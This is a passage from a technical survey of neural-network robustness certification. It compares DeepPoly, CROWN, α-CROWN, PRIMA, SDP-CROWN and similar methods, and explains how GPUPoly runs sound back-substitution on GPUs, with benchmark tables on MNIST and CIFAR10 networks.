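The DeepPoly times in this test are misleading because Tran and colleagues reimplemented both competing methods in their own tool, NNV. Its version of DeepPoly finds neuron ranges by solving linear programs instead of by back-substitution. The precision figure is more trustworthy, because a linear program over the same bounds gives ranges at least as tight as back-substitution does.

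Differences were much smaller on image classifiers. Tran and colleagues searched for the largest radius each method could certify for one MNIST image on a network with five hidden layers and 140 neurons. That radius was 0.00248 with zonotopes, 0.00255 with DeepPoly and 0.00269 with star sets, while their exact method reached 0.0036. On two networks with a single hidden layer, the three approximate methods certified the same radius to four decimal places.

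*SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness with its own benchmark, reports a broader test on 14 CIFAR10 networks with 50 to about 200,000 neurons. Half were trained with PGD and half with CROWN-IBP. Each certifier had 60 seconds per image on a 24-core machine with a GPU, and timeouts counted as failures. The radius was 8/255, far larger than in the CIFAR10 tests above. The table below shows the convolutional networks, labelled A to D from smallest to largest. Percentages are of all 100 test images, including those the network misclassified.

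| Network and training | Fast-Lin | CROWN | DeepPoly | Intervals | Withstood a PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, PGD | 3% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 34% |
| B, PGD | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 33% |
| C, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| D, PGD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| A, CROWN-IBP | 26% | 33% | 33% | 34% | 34% |
| B, CROWN-IBP | 15% | 20% | 20% | 35% | 39% |
| C, CROWN-IBP | 7% | 0% | 7% | 38% | 40% |
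| D, CROWN-IBP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 31% |

CROWN and DeepPoly scored the same on 13 of the 14 networks, as expected from their shared method. The exception was network C with CROWN-IBP training, where CROWN scored zero. It may have run out of time, since the scores don't distinguish a timeout from a loose bound. This was also the only case in which either certifier proved less than Fast-Lin.

The ranking among the three certifiers mattered little on the larger networks. With PGD training, none of them proved more than 1% of images robust on networks B, C and D, although at least a third of the images withstood the attack. With CROWN-IBP training, plain intervals proved far more images robust than any of the three on the same architectures. On network D, they proved 28%, while the linear certifiers proved none.

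## What limits the precision of these certifiers, and what does it cost to go further?

DeepZ, Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly all relax each unstable ReLU separately, using only the range of that neuron's own input. This limits what they can prove, however well they choose their linear bounds. Salman and colleagues described the limit in 2019 and used more than 22 years of processor time to measure how much a certifier would gain by reaching it. The gain was modest, and on most networks the results at the limit were still far from the exact answers. Later methods therefore either approach the limit faster or exceed it.

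### The triangle and the single-neuron limit

For a ReLU y = max(0, x) with x between l < 0 and u > 0, the tightest convex enclosure is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its three sides are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

The triangle's three corners lie on the ReLU's graph, so any convex set that contains the graph, including the regions these four certifiers use, also contains the triangle.

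A certifier can solve a linear program that keeps all three inequalities for every unstable neuron, adds the weighted sums as equations, and minimises the difference between two outputs. For the same neuron ranges, its answer is at least as tight as any bound from the four certifiers, because it uses smaller regions and considers all neurons together. Linear programs can also compute the ranges of hidden neurons, which shrinks the triangles in later layers. Salman and colleagues call the full procedure LP-ALL and its result the "convex relaxation barrier". They also prove that switching to a dual problem, as Wong and Kolter did, cannot give a tighter bound.

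In the small network from Singh and colleagues, DeepPoly's upper bound on x₇ = x₅ + x₆ was 3, while the true maximum is 2. The linear program also gives 3, because at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where x₃ and x₄ both equal 1, each triangle allows a ReLU output of 1.5 instead of the true output of 1. Each triangle is already as small as possible for an input range of [−2, 2], so choosing different lines for the separate neurons cannot lower this bound.

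### How much the triangles gain in practice

Salman and colleagues compared LP-ALL with Wong and Kolter's method, whose bounds match Fast-Lin's. They used a mixed-integer solver for near-exact answers, representing whether each ReLU is active as a 0-or-1 variable. The solver had a one-hour limit, so on the harder networks it gave only a range for the true answer.

The table shows their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true robust error is the share of test images for which the network misclassifies at least one point in the ball. The last two columns give the share of test images that each method fails to prove robust.

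| Training and radius | True robust error | LP-ALL | Fast-Lin-type bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ε = 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| Normal, ε = 0.03 | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 4.2–5.8% | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Provable, ε = 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |
| Provable, ε = 0.3 | 59.9% | 60.2% | 66.9% |

Even if the true error is at the top of its range, LP-ALL closed only 20% to 45% of the gap in every test on normally trained and PGD-trained networks. It closed nearly all of the gap on the provably trained network at ε = 0.3, but that network misclassified 39% of the unaltered images.

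A second experiment measured the largest radius that each method could certify, on ten images per network. For a PGD-trained MNIST network with nine layers of 500 neurons, the mean radius was 0.021 with Fast-Lin-type bounds and 0.029 with LP-ALL, while an attack found adversarial examples at a mean radius of 0.129. The true limit lies between 0.029 and 0.129. Across the MNIST networks that were not provably trained, the attack's radius was roughly 1.5 to 5 times LP-ALL's.

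These tests did not include CROWN or DeepPoly. Both usually start from tighter bounds than Fast-Lin, so the triangle relaxation would probably improve their results even less.

LP-ALL is also far too slow for routine use because it solves a linear program for every neuron. Salman and colleagues estimate that a network of 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 programs for ten images. At ten seconds each, these would take around 11 days on one processor. They spread the work over 1,000 machines.

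### Optimising the slopes: α-CROWN

α-CROWN gets most of the benefit of the triangles without a linear-programming solver. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, start from CROWN's back-substitution but treat the slope of each lower line as a variable between 0 and 1. The final bound is a differentiable function of the slopes, so the certifier can improve it by gradient ascent. Since every slope in that range is sound, it can stop at any point with a valid bound.

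The small network with 0.1 added to x₃ and x₄ makes a convenient example. CROWN chose slopes of 1 and obtained a lower bound of −0.8 on x₁₁ − x₁₂, which proves nothing. Let λ be the slope for the first two ReLUs and ν the slope for the ReLU after x₇. Then

- x₇ ≥ λ(x₃ + x₄) = λ(2x₁ + 0.2) ≥ −1.8λ
- x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1 ≥ 1 − 1.8λν

At λ = ν = 1, the gradient is −1.8 with respect to both slopes. One step of size 0.5 lowers both slopes to 0.1 and raises the bound to about 0.98, which proves the property. The best possible value is 1.

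With fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program over triangles. Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than this program because the slopes also affect the ranges of the hidden neurons. Gradient ascent can tighten these ranges together with the output bound, whereas the linear program keeps them fixed. In their illustration, α-CROWN soon gave a tighter bound than a program built from unoptimised ranges, and a new program built from the optimised ranges was only slightly tighter still. α-CROWN cannot give a tighter bound than LP-ALL, which computes every range as tightly as the triangles allow.

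Each gradient step repeats the back-substitution, and the slopes take up memory. Xu and colleagues still report that the method is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program, because it runs on a GPU. When they used it inside branch and bound on their deepest CIFAR10 network, verification took an average of 82 seconds per property, compared with 1,846 seconds for the best verifier based on linear programs. α-CROWN has since run on a CIFAR10 network with about 65,000 neurons, taking 47 seconds per image on a V100 GPU.

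### Solving exactly for some neurons: RefineZono

RefineZono, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, adds exact solving to DeepZ. It runs an ordinary zonotope pass, then recomputes the ranges of selected neurons with mixed-integer programs in the early layers and faster linear programs in later ones. It uses the tighter ranges in DeepZ's ReLU rule. If a solver runs out of time, its best bound so far is still valid.

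In the small network, DeepZ gives x₇ a range of [−1, 3]. A mixed-integer program finds the true range, [0, 2], so the next ReLU becomes stable and needs no relaxation. Linear programs that use triangle relaxations cannot find the upper limit of 2, so RefineZono needs integer variables to get past the precision limit of single-neuron relaxations. These variables also take the most computation, so RefineZono uses them sparingly, and in a large network most neurons keep ranges from faster methods.

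### Relaxing more than one variable at a time

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of the weighted sum that enters a ReLU. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets a tighter relaxation by treating the weighted sum and its ReLU as one function of several inputs, but it still handles one neuron at a time.

This is enough to tighten the bound on x₇ to its exact maximum. Since x₁ is at most 1, x₅ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is at most 1 + x₂. Similarly, x₆ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives x₇ ≤ 2. The triangle for x₅ gives only x₅ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, which allows x₅ = 1 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, where the true value is 0.

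A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many of these inequalities, so the certifier must generate them as needed. On networks from the ERAN collection, a fast propagation algorithm that used them did better than the strongest possible algorithm limited to triangles.

kPoly, also by Singh and colleagues (2019), relaxes a group of k ReLUs together. In the small network, x₃ and x₄ each range over [−2, 2], but they cannot both be 2. The possible pairs form a diamond, |x₃| + |x₄| ≤ 2. The sum of the two ReLU outputs is at most |x₃| + |x₄|, so x₅ + x₆ ≤ 2. Two separate triangles cannot express this inequality.

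For each group, kPoly must find the smallest convex shape around all the possible inputs and outputs. With k inputs and k outputs, the shape has 2k dimensions, and the computation needed to find it exactly grows quickly with k. Singh and colleagues tested kPoly and RefineZono on networks of up to roughly 100,000 neurons, but this computation limits how many groups kPoly can handle and how large they can be.

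Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, replace the exact computation with a faster approximation. (This is a different Müller from the one behind GPUPoly.) Their certifier handles a layer in four steps:

1. Choose overlapping groups of typically three to five neurons. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 166 million groups of three, so PRIMA uses only a small selection.
2. Enclose the possible inputs of each group in a simple polytope with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, which is 26 for k = 3 and 242 for k = 5.
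3. Split the polytope where each input is zero. Every ReLU is linear on each piece, so PRIMA can compute the outputs exactly there and then enclose the pieces in one convex shape. The approximate method for this last operation takes polynomial time and stays sound.
4. Add the resulting inequalities for all the groups to a linear program.

PRIMA can process up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods. It verified up to 14% more images than earlier certifiers on ReLU networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks, but only matched them on some of the ReLU networks. The largest network, a driving model with more than 100,000 neurons, took a few minutes to verify. That is practical for a single property but much slower than DeepPoly's back-substitution on a GPU. PRIMA is also not exact, and it left about a fifth of the possibly robust images undecided on the small MNIST network described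 earlier.

### Why Euclidean balls are harder

All the methods so far were built mainly for L∞ balls, which are boxes. A Euclidean (L2) ball of radius ρ limits the total change, because it contains every input within a straight-line distance ρ of the original image. On CIFAR10, a radius of 8/255 lets one of the 3,072 values change by eight brightness steps, or all of them by about a seventh of a step each.

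The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is about 55 times for CIFAR10's 3072 input dimensions. Back-substitution can minimise its final formula over the exact ball, but it chooses the lines that bound each ReLU using each neuron's range separately. These lines must therefore hold for combinations of neuron values that no input in the ball can produce.

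Two ReLUs on a disc of radius 1 show the effect. Each input ranges over [−1, 1], so the usual upper lines add up to

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1

The constant 1 is needed only at corners such as (1, 1), which lie outside the disc. On the disc, 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 is enough. With n neurons and a ball centred at zero, the constant can be up to √n times too large.

Semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices, can describe how neurons vary together in a ball. But they need about n² parameters for a layer of n neurons, and their runtime grows roughly with n³. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, derived a bound from such a program that adds just one parameter, λ, per layer. For a ball with centre x̂ and radius ρ, any slopes g and any λ > 0, it states that

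c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x − ½[λ(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ]

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ, gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ, 0). The certifier takes the slopes g from α-CROWN and adjusts λ by gradient ascent along with them. For the disc, this gives the exact constant, 1/√2. The rest of the back-substitution stays the same.

On the CIFAR10 network ConvLarge, which has about 65,000 neurons including inputs, α-CROWN verified 2.5% of 200 test images at ρ = 8/255, and SDP-CROWN verified 63.5%. They took 47 and 73 seconds per image, respectively. An attack showed that at most 72.5% of the images could be robust. A full semidefinite program was much tighter than SDP-CROWN on the smallest MNIST network, verifying 53% of images compared with 32.5%. However, it took about 18 minutes per image instead of 2.5 seconds, and was too slow for the other eight networks.

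Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. This makes Euclidean certification easier. Simply multiplying the limits for each layer verified 47.5% on ConvLarge, far more than α-CROWN did.

### Affine-image SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN does much worse on networks without this special training, because it can lose precision when it passes the ball from one layer to the next. A weight matrix stretches and rotates the ball into a tilted ellipsoid. SDP-CROWN encloses this in a new ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons, which can be far too wide in directions where the true shape is narrow. The slopes it takes from α-CROWN also loosen the bounds, since they were chosen for boxes.

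Chiu and colleagues later published a successor that addresses both problems. It keeps the *affine image*, the set of all Wx + b for x in the previous ellipsoid, and optimises the slopes freely. The affine image of the input ball is exact in the first layer, but in later layers it carries over any looseness from the layer before.

The method replaces the large matrix condition that using the affine image directly would require at every step with a stricter one that is easy to check. A number σ must be at least Mᵢᵢ + Σ(lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every row i of a matrix M, where the sum is over j ≠ i and the positive weights l are adjustable. Convolutional layers make most entries of M zero, and the GPU program skips these zeros.

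The table gives the results for the five networks without Lipschitz training. Percentages are of all test images, and times are averages per image. The BICCOS verifier adds branch and bound and extra linear constraints to α-CROWN, and it has a time limit of 150 seconds.

| Network | ρ | α-CROWN | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image version | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.15 | 3% (2 s) | 30.5% (112 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 98% |
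| MNIST, PGD | 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 3.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR10, normal | 8/255 | 5% (2 s) | 25% (104 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 13.5% (123 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 63.5% |
| CIFAR10, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 13.5% (116 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 53% |

The new method verified a larger share of images than the best earlier method, by 27, 57.5, 17, 26 and 23 percentage points (the paper writes these differences as percentages). On the three CIFAR10 networks, it took about three times as long as SDP-CROWN. Adding branch and bound raised the five shares to between 42% and 96.5%, and took 7 to 49 seconds per image.

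However, these networks are small, with layer sizes that add up to about 4,800 ReLUs for MNIST and 6,200 for CIFAR10. The only test near 65,000 neurons used the Lipschitz-trained ConvLarge, where the verified share rose from 63.5% to 66.5%. The method's main theorem extends to L∞ balls, but all reported experiments use Euclidean balls.

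## How does GPUPoly fit back-substitution onto a GPU?

GPUPoly keeps DeepPoly's relaxation and changes only how the calculation is carried out. It bounds each ReLU with the same two lines, so it has the same single-neuron limit. Müller and colleagues rewrote back-substitution for graphics processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once but have little memory. The Nvidia V100 in their experiments had 16 GB of memory, while its host computer had 512 GB. They also wanted to keep DeepPoly's floating-point soundness, which ruled out the standard GPU libraries.

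### One step as a matrix product

To find the ranges of a whole layer, the certifier back-substitutes from every neuron in it. The coefficients form a matrix M, with one row for each neuron whose range the certifier wants and one column for each earlier neuron that the formulas currently mention. If those earlier neurons are weighted sums with weight matrix F, replacing them by their formulas gives

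M_new = M · F

The entry in row h and column j is the sum, over every intermediate neuron i, of the coefficient of i in row h times the weight from j to i. Any cancellation between terms happens within this sum. The constants are computed the same way.

At a ReLU layer, the sign of each coefficient decides whether the upper or the lower line applies. Each ReLU has only one input, so this step just multiplies every coefficient by a slope. That takes about N² multiplications for a layer of N neurons, compared with N³ for the matrix product, and Müller and colleagues concentrate on the matrix product.

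In the small network, x₇ = x₅ + x₆ and x₈ = x₅ − x₆, so M starts with the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the upper bounds, GPUPoly multiplies each positive coefficient by 0.5, the slope of the upper line, and each negative one by 0, the slope of the lower line. The rows become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0). The first layer's weights are also (1, 1) and (1, −1), and multiplying by them gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Adding the constants 2 and 1 gives x₇ ≤ x₁ + 2 and x₈ ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, the same bounds as in the calculation by hand.

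No row depends on any other, so a GPU can process thousands of them at the same time. Back-substitution is a much larger job than backpropagation, the backward pass used in training, which GPUs do very well. It starts again from every hidden layer, with a row for each neuron there, while backpropagation starts from a single number, the training loss, at the end of the network.

### Why dense matrices run out of memory

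In a fully connected network, M has few zeros, so GPUPoly uses an ordinary dense product. Convolutional layers are usually much larger, and their matrices consist mostly of zeros.

A layer with 32 × 32 positions and 64 channels has 65,536 neurons. Substituting it into an equally large layer gives a matrix of 65,536² coefficients, about 4.3 billion. In single precision, at four bytes each, they fill 16 GiB, the entire memory of the V100. The certifier needs separate matrices for the lower and upper bounds, has to read the old coefficients while it writes the new ones, and stores two numbers per coefficient to keep the arithmetic sound. Each of these requirements doubles the memory, so holding everything at once would take 128 GiB.

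*Neural Network Robustness Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Singh and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the GPUPoly paper, does the same calculation for a layer of 100,000 neurons in double precision and gets 640 GB.

Most of that memory would hold zeros, because with a 3 × 3 filter each neuron depends on only 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 neurons of the previous layer, or 0.9% of them. One step of a dense product would also take 65,536³ multiplications, about 281 trillion, most of them by zero.

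General-purpose libraries such as PyTorch do not exploit this pattern of zeros. Müller and colleagues report that a PyTorch version of full CROWN ran out of memory on most of their networks. But libraries are more flexible. According to Ladner and colleagues, the certifier α,β-CROWN runs its bound propagation on PyTorch and CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform) and supports recurrent networks, Transformers and many kinds of nonlinear function. GPUPoly's hand-written code covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks.

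### Dependence sets

GPUPoly avoids the zeros by working out in advance which coefficients can be nonzero. The *first dependence set* of a neuron contains the neurons that feed directly into it. The second contains the neurons that feed into those in the first, and so on back to the input. After m steps of back-substitution, a neuron's formula can contain only neurons in its m-th dependence set, so its row needs columns only for those neurons.

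The set depends only on which neurons are connected, not on the connection weights. In the small network, x₁₂ = x₁₀, but the first dependence set of x₁₂ also contains x₉, because x₉ is connected to x₁₂ with a weight of zero. Storing a few such zeros does no harm and lets the program avoid searching for the non-zero entries.

For convolutional layers, the dependence set is a solid block, W positions wide, W high and as deep as the number of channels. Its width starts at 1 and grows with each layer according to

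W_next = (W − 1)·s + f

where f is the filter size and s the stride, the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. Neighbouring positions in the current block are s apart in the previous layer, so W of them span (W − 1)·s steps, and the filter at the end adds its own width.

The table applies this to the 65,536-neuron layer, assuming all layers are the same size and use 3 × 3 filters with stride 1.

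| Layers back | W | Coefficients per row | Share of a full row | One matrix, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 576 | 0.9% | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 | 1,600 | 2.4% | 0.42 GB |
| 3 | 7 | 3,136 | 4.8% | 0.82 GB |
| 4 | 9 | 5,184 | 7.9% | 1.36 GB |
| 5 | 11 | 7,744 | 11.8% | 2.03 GB |
| 16 | 33, cut to 32 | 65,536 | 100% | 17.2 GB (16 GiB) |

After five layers, the matrix takes about 2 GB instead of 16 GiB. The saving shrinks with depth, and after 16 layers a block can cover the whole layer. Larger strides make the block grow faster. With stride 2, its width W goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and 31 in four layers, although the earlier layers of such a network are usually wider too.

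The program also has to locate each block. Without padding, the block for a neuron in column w starts at column S·w, where S is the product of the strides passed so far, and the same holds for rows. GPUPoly stores each block as a small dense array, which suits a GPU because its threads work best when they all do the same thing to neighbouring numbers. The CPU version of DeepPoly also saves memory, by storing a neuron's index next to each coefficient, but this leaves the coefficients in irregular lists.

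### Going back through a convolution

In one dimension, one step looks like this. Suppose a filter with weights (1, 2, 1) computes y₀ = x₀ + 2x₁ + x₂ and y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and the current formula is 3y₀ − y₁. The certifier lays down a copy of the filter for each y, scaled by its coefficient and shifted by one place:

- 3y₀ contributes (3, 6, 3, 0)
- −y₁ contributes (0, −1, −2, −1)

The sum is 3x₀ + 5x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The block has grown from two neurons to four, which matches the recurrence. This operation is called a transposed convolution.

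GPUPoly does the same in two dimensions with many channels:

1. Take a row of M, which belongs to one neuron, and set its new block of coefficients to zero.
2. Go through the positions (w, h) of the current block and, for each one, through the positions (p, q) of the filter.
3. Compute the matching position in the previous layer, a = w·s + p and b = h·s + q.
4. For each channel c of the previous layer, multiply the current coefficients at (w, h) by the filter weights that connect them to c, add up the products over the current channels, and add the result to the new coefficient at (a, b, c).

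(The pseudocode in both versions of the paper sets the new coefficient to zero inside the loops. Taken literally, that would erase what the overlapping filter copies had already contributed.)

In the table, the step from the fourth to the fifth layer back takes 9 × 9 × 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 multiplications per row, or about 3 million. A dense product would take 4.3 billion, around 1,400 times as many.

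The GPU handles different rows in parallel and, within a row, different channels c. The coefficients for neighbouring channels lie next to each other in memory, so neighbouring threads read and write neighbouring addresses, which is the fastest pattern on a GPU. Each thread sums over the current channels, and the loops over positions run sequentially. The 2020 version assigned each row to a separate group of threads, with a target of at least 128 threads per group. A layer with only 64 channels was too small to fill a group, so the program also spread the filter positions over threads, which added some waiting while the threads synchronised.

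Many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers. When back-substitution starts there, GPUPoly uses dense matrix products until it reaches the last convolutional layer. From that point, every row covers the whole layer, so dependence sets no longer save memory, but GPUPoly still skips the zeros in the filter matrix.

### Residual blocks

A residual network contains blocks that pass their input through two branches and add the results. The original DeepPoly did not support these blocks. The addition is a weighted sum and needs no relaxation, but back-substitution has two paths back to the start of the block.

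GPUPoly copies the coefficients at the end of a residual block into both branches, back-substitutes through each branch separately, and adds the two results neuron by neuron where the branches began. It must add them before computing any bounds to keep the bounds tight. Suppose back-substitution gives 2v through the first branch and −1.5v through the second, for the same neuron v in [−1, 1]. The sum is 0.5v, which is at most 0.5. Bounding the branches separately would give an upper bound of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

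The two blocks of coefficients can have different sizes. A branch with two 3 × 3 convolutions leads back to a 5 × 5 block, while a shortcut that passes values through unchanged leads back to a single position, which must line up with the centre of the larger block. In all the networks in the 2020 experiments, one branch's block contained the other's. If neither block contains the other, Müller and colleagues suggest using a larger block that encloses both, which would store some extra zeros but not change the bounds.

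Branches also take more memory. While the program works through the first branch, it must keep the coefficients from the end of the block for the second. It must then keep the first branch's result until the second is done. Memory therefore has to hold three sets of coefficients per row instead of two. If back-substitution starts from a neuron inside a branch, the program follows only that branch back, because the other branch does not affect the neuron.

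### Skipping neurons that are already stable

On some networks, GPUPoly saves the most computation by skipping back-substitutions. It uses a hidden neuron's range only to decide how to relax the neuron's ReLU. Once the range shows that the neuron is stable, tightening the range further does not change the relaxation.

The 2021 version uses this in a procedure that its authors call early termination:

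1. Push intervals through the whole network to get a rough range for every neuron.
2. Go through the ReLU layers in order. At each one, select the neurons whose ranges still contain both negative and positive values.
3. Back-substitute from these neurons only. Along the way, recompute their ranges from the bounds of the layer just reached, and drop every row whose neuron turns out to be stable.
4. Store the new ranges, push intervals forward again to improve the ranges of later layers, and go on to the next ReLU layer.

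In the small network, the interval pass already shows that x₇ is stable, so GPUPoly skips that row and back-substitutes only from x₈. The final lower bound is still 1.

The same reasoning works layer by layer in larger networks. Stable neurons get their exact formulas however loose the range that showed them to be stable. Unstable neurons go through full back-substitution with earlier-layer formulas that already match DeepPoly's, so they get the same ranges and the same lines. Müller and colleagues therefore state that early termination guarantees the original result. This guarantee seems to need a small qualification, because the stored ranges of skipped neurons can stay wider than necessary. Their version of back-substitution also computes candidate bounds directly from such ranges at each layer, and in principle one of those could be looser. This made no visible difference in practice,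 as GPUPoly and DeepPoly verified the same number of images on all six networks on which the researchers ran both.

Dropping rows leaves gaps in the matrix, and threads assigned to the gaps would have nothing to do. GPUPoly closes them by copying the remaining rows into a smaller matrix. Each thread looks after one row and has to find out where to copy it without waiting for all the others. A *parallel prefix sum* tells each thread how many rows before its own are staying:

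| Row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still unstable (1 = yes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unstable rows before it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| New position | 0 | dropped | 1 | 2 | dropped | 3 |

No two remaining rows get the same position, so all the threads can copy at once. A second array records the original row numbers, here 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the program can assign the finished ranges to the right neurons. Computing the counts is quick because threads can add up pairs, then groups of four, then groups of eight, and so on, so 16 rounds are enough for 65,536 rows.

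The interval passes add little work. For n layers of N neurons, one pass takes on the order of nN² operations, so even repeating it after every layer takes about n²N², compared with n²N³ for full back-substitution. If nearly every neuron is unstable, GPUPoly does all of DeepPoly's work plus the interval passes.

How much early termination saves depends on how the network was trained. In networks trained for provability, most rows drop out before any back-substitution begins. On their conference poster, Müller and colleagues report that PGD-trained networks are the exception, with almost no savings from early termination.

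The 2020 version had no early termination. On DiffAI-trained residual networks, it saved time by stopping each back-substitution once it had fully crossed a residual block and inserting numerical ranges there. This caused little loss of precision on those networks. On PGD-trained networks, where the loss was significant, back-substitution continued to the input.

### Working in chunks

Even with dependence sets, the matrix for a deep network can be too large for the GPU's memory. Since the rows are independent, GPUPoly can process one group of rows, store their ranges, and reuse the memory for the next group. The group size does not affect the results.

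The 2020 paper gives a rule for choosing the size of a chunk. A row needs the most memory at the step where its old and new blocks together are largest. If they have μ coefficients in total, the program takes the largest number of rows t for which

64 · t · μ ≤ memory in bytes

The factor 64 comes from eight-byte numbers, doubled for reading and writing, doubled again for lower and upper bounds, and once more for sound arithmetic. (Since μ already includes both the old and the new block, the rule seems to leave about half the memory free.)

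For the 65,536-neuron layer, five layers back, μ = 5,184 + 7,744 = 12,928. A card with 16 GiB can hold about 20,800 rows at a time, so the layer needs four chunks. Once the blocks cover whole layers, μ is 131,072, only 2,048 rows fit, and the layer needs 32 chunks. Chunking removes the memory limit on the number of rows, but the multiplications still take just as long. The 2021 version combines chunking with early termination, so the chunks contain only rows for neurons that are still unstable.

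### Sound arithmetic on a GPU

Rounding is a particular problem on parallel hardware, where many threads contribute to one sum and the order of the additions can vary. The poster gives an example in single precision, where 1 and 2⁻²⁴ can both be stored exactly but their sum rounds to 1. Computing (2⁻²⁴ + 1) − 1 therefore gives 0, while 2⁻²⁴ + (1 − 1) gives 2⁻²⁴.

Like DeepZ and DeepPoly, GPUPoly handles rounding error by using interval coefficients with outward rounding, also called directed rounding. In the example, 2⁻²⁴ + 1 becomes the interval [1, 1 + 2⁻²³], whose ends are neighbouring floating-point numbers. Subtracting 1 leaves [0, 2⁻²³], which contains both possible answers.

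This handles rounding inside the certifier, but the network also rounds when it classifies an image, and it may add its terms in any order. To account for this, GPUPoly moves each term of every sum to the next machine number in whichever direction loosens the bound.

Interval coefficients complicate the sign rule at a ReLU. A coefficient that should cancel to zero may instead become a tiny interval around zero, and then neither of the ReLU's bounding lines is safe for every value in the interval. In that case, DeepPoly (Singh et al.) replaces the whole term with a bound computed from the neuron's numerical range. This loses little precision because the coefficient is so small.

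Storing two numbers per coefficient doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of operations. Multiplying two intervals takes four products and a search for the smallest and largest. GPUPoly needs only two products because the network's weights are plain numbers. A positive weight multiplies both ends of the interval, and a negative one also swaps them. But each end must be rounded in its own direction, and standard matrix libraries do not let a program set the rounding direction for individual operations. Müller and colleagues therefore wrote their own multiply-and-add operation and built it into CUTLASS, an Nvidia code library that splits large matrix products into small tiles.

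Few other certifiers use directed rounding on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, list GPUPoly among the few tools with directed rounding and say that PyRAT lacks it on GPUs because of PyTorch. Their GPU solver, JET, also rounds outward, but it splits the input region and propagates intervals instead of back-substituting.

Sound arithmetic can also be slow on a CPU. With it enabled, PyRAT's CPU version solved only one of nine test problems within five minutes. Tsao and Talbot attribute this to the time the processor spends switching between rounding modes. CUDA programs avoid this delay because they can set the rounding direction for each instruction.

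## How much did GPUPoly prove on networks of up to a million neurons, and how fast?

GPUPoly verified more than half of the candidates on every network in its 2021 evaluation, including 229 of 356 on ResNet34, a residual network with 967,000 neurons. Its median runtime per image ranged from half a millisecond to more than six minutes, depending more on how the networks were trained than on their size.

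Müller and colleagues tested 16 networks, five for MNIST and eleven for CIFAR10, with 3,010 to 967,000 neurons. Three were trained normally, two with PGD and eleven with provable training, of which seven used DiffAI and four used CROWN-IBP. GPUPoly and the certifier CROWN-IBP ran on a V100 GPU with 16 GB of memory, and DeepPoly ran on a 14-core server processor.

### Fully connected and convolutional networks

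On these ten networks, Müller and colleagues used all 10,000 test images and the public implementation of CROWN-IBP. Times are medians per image.

| Network | Neurons | Training | ε | Candidates | CROWN-IBP verified | GPUPoly verified | CROWN-IBP time | GPUPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×500 | 3,010 | Normal | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 0.13 ms | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST ConvBig | 48K | DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 | 0.22 ms | 0.54 ms |
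| MNIST ConvSuper | 88K | Normal | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 0.30 ms | 266 ms |
| MNIST IBP-large 0.2 | 176K | CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 | 0.19 ms | 9.04 ms |
| MNIST IBP-large 0.4 | 176K | CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 0.19 ms | 2.92 ms |
| CIFAR10 6×500 | 3,010 | Normal | 1/500 | 5,607 | 0 | 4,519 | 0.20 ms | 8.04 ms |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 62K | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,599 | 1,654 | 2,650 | 0.32 ms | 0.73 ms |
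| CIFAR10 ConvLarge | 230K | DiffAI | 8/255 | 4,615 | 1,672 | 2,838 | 0.90 ms | 4.54 ms |
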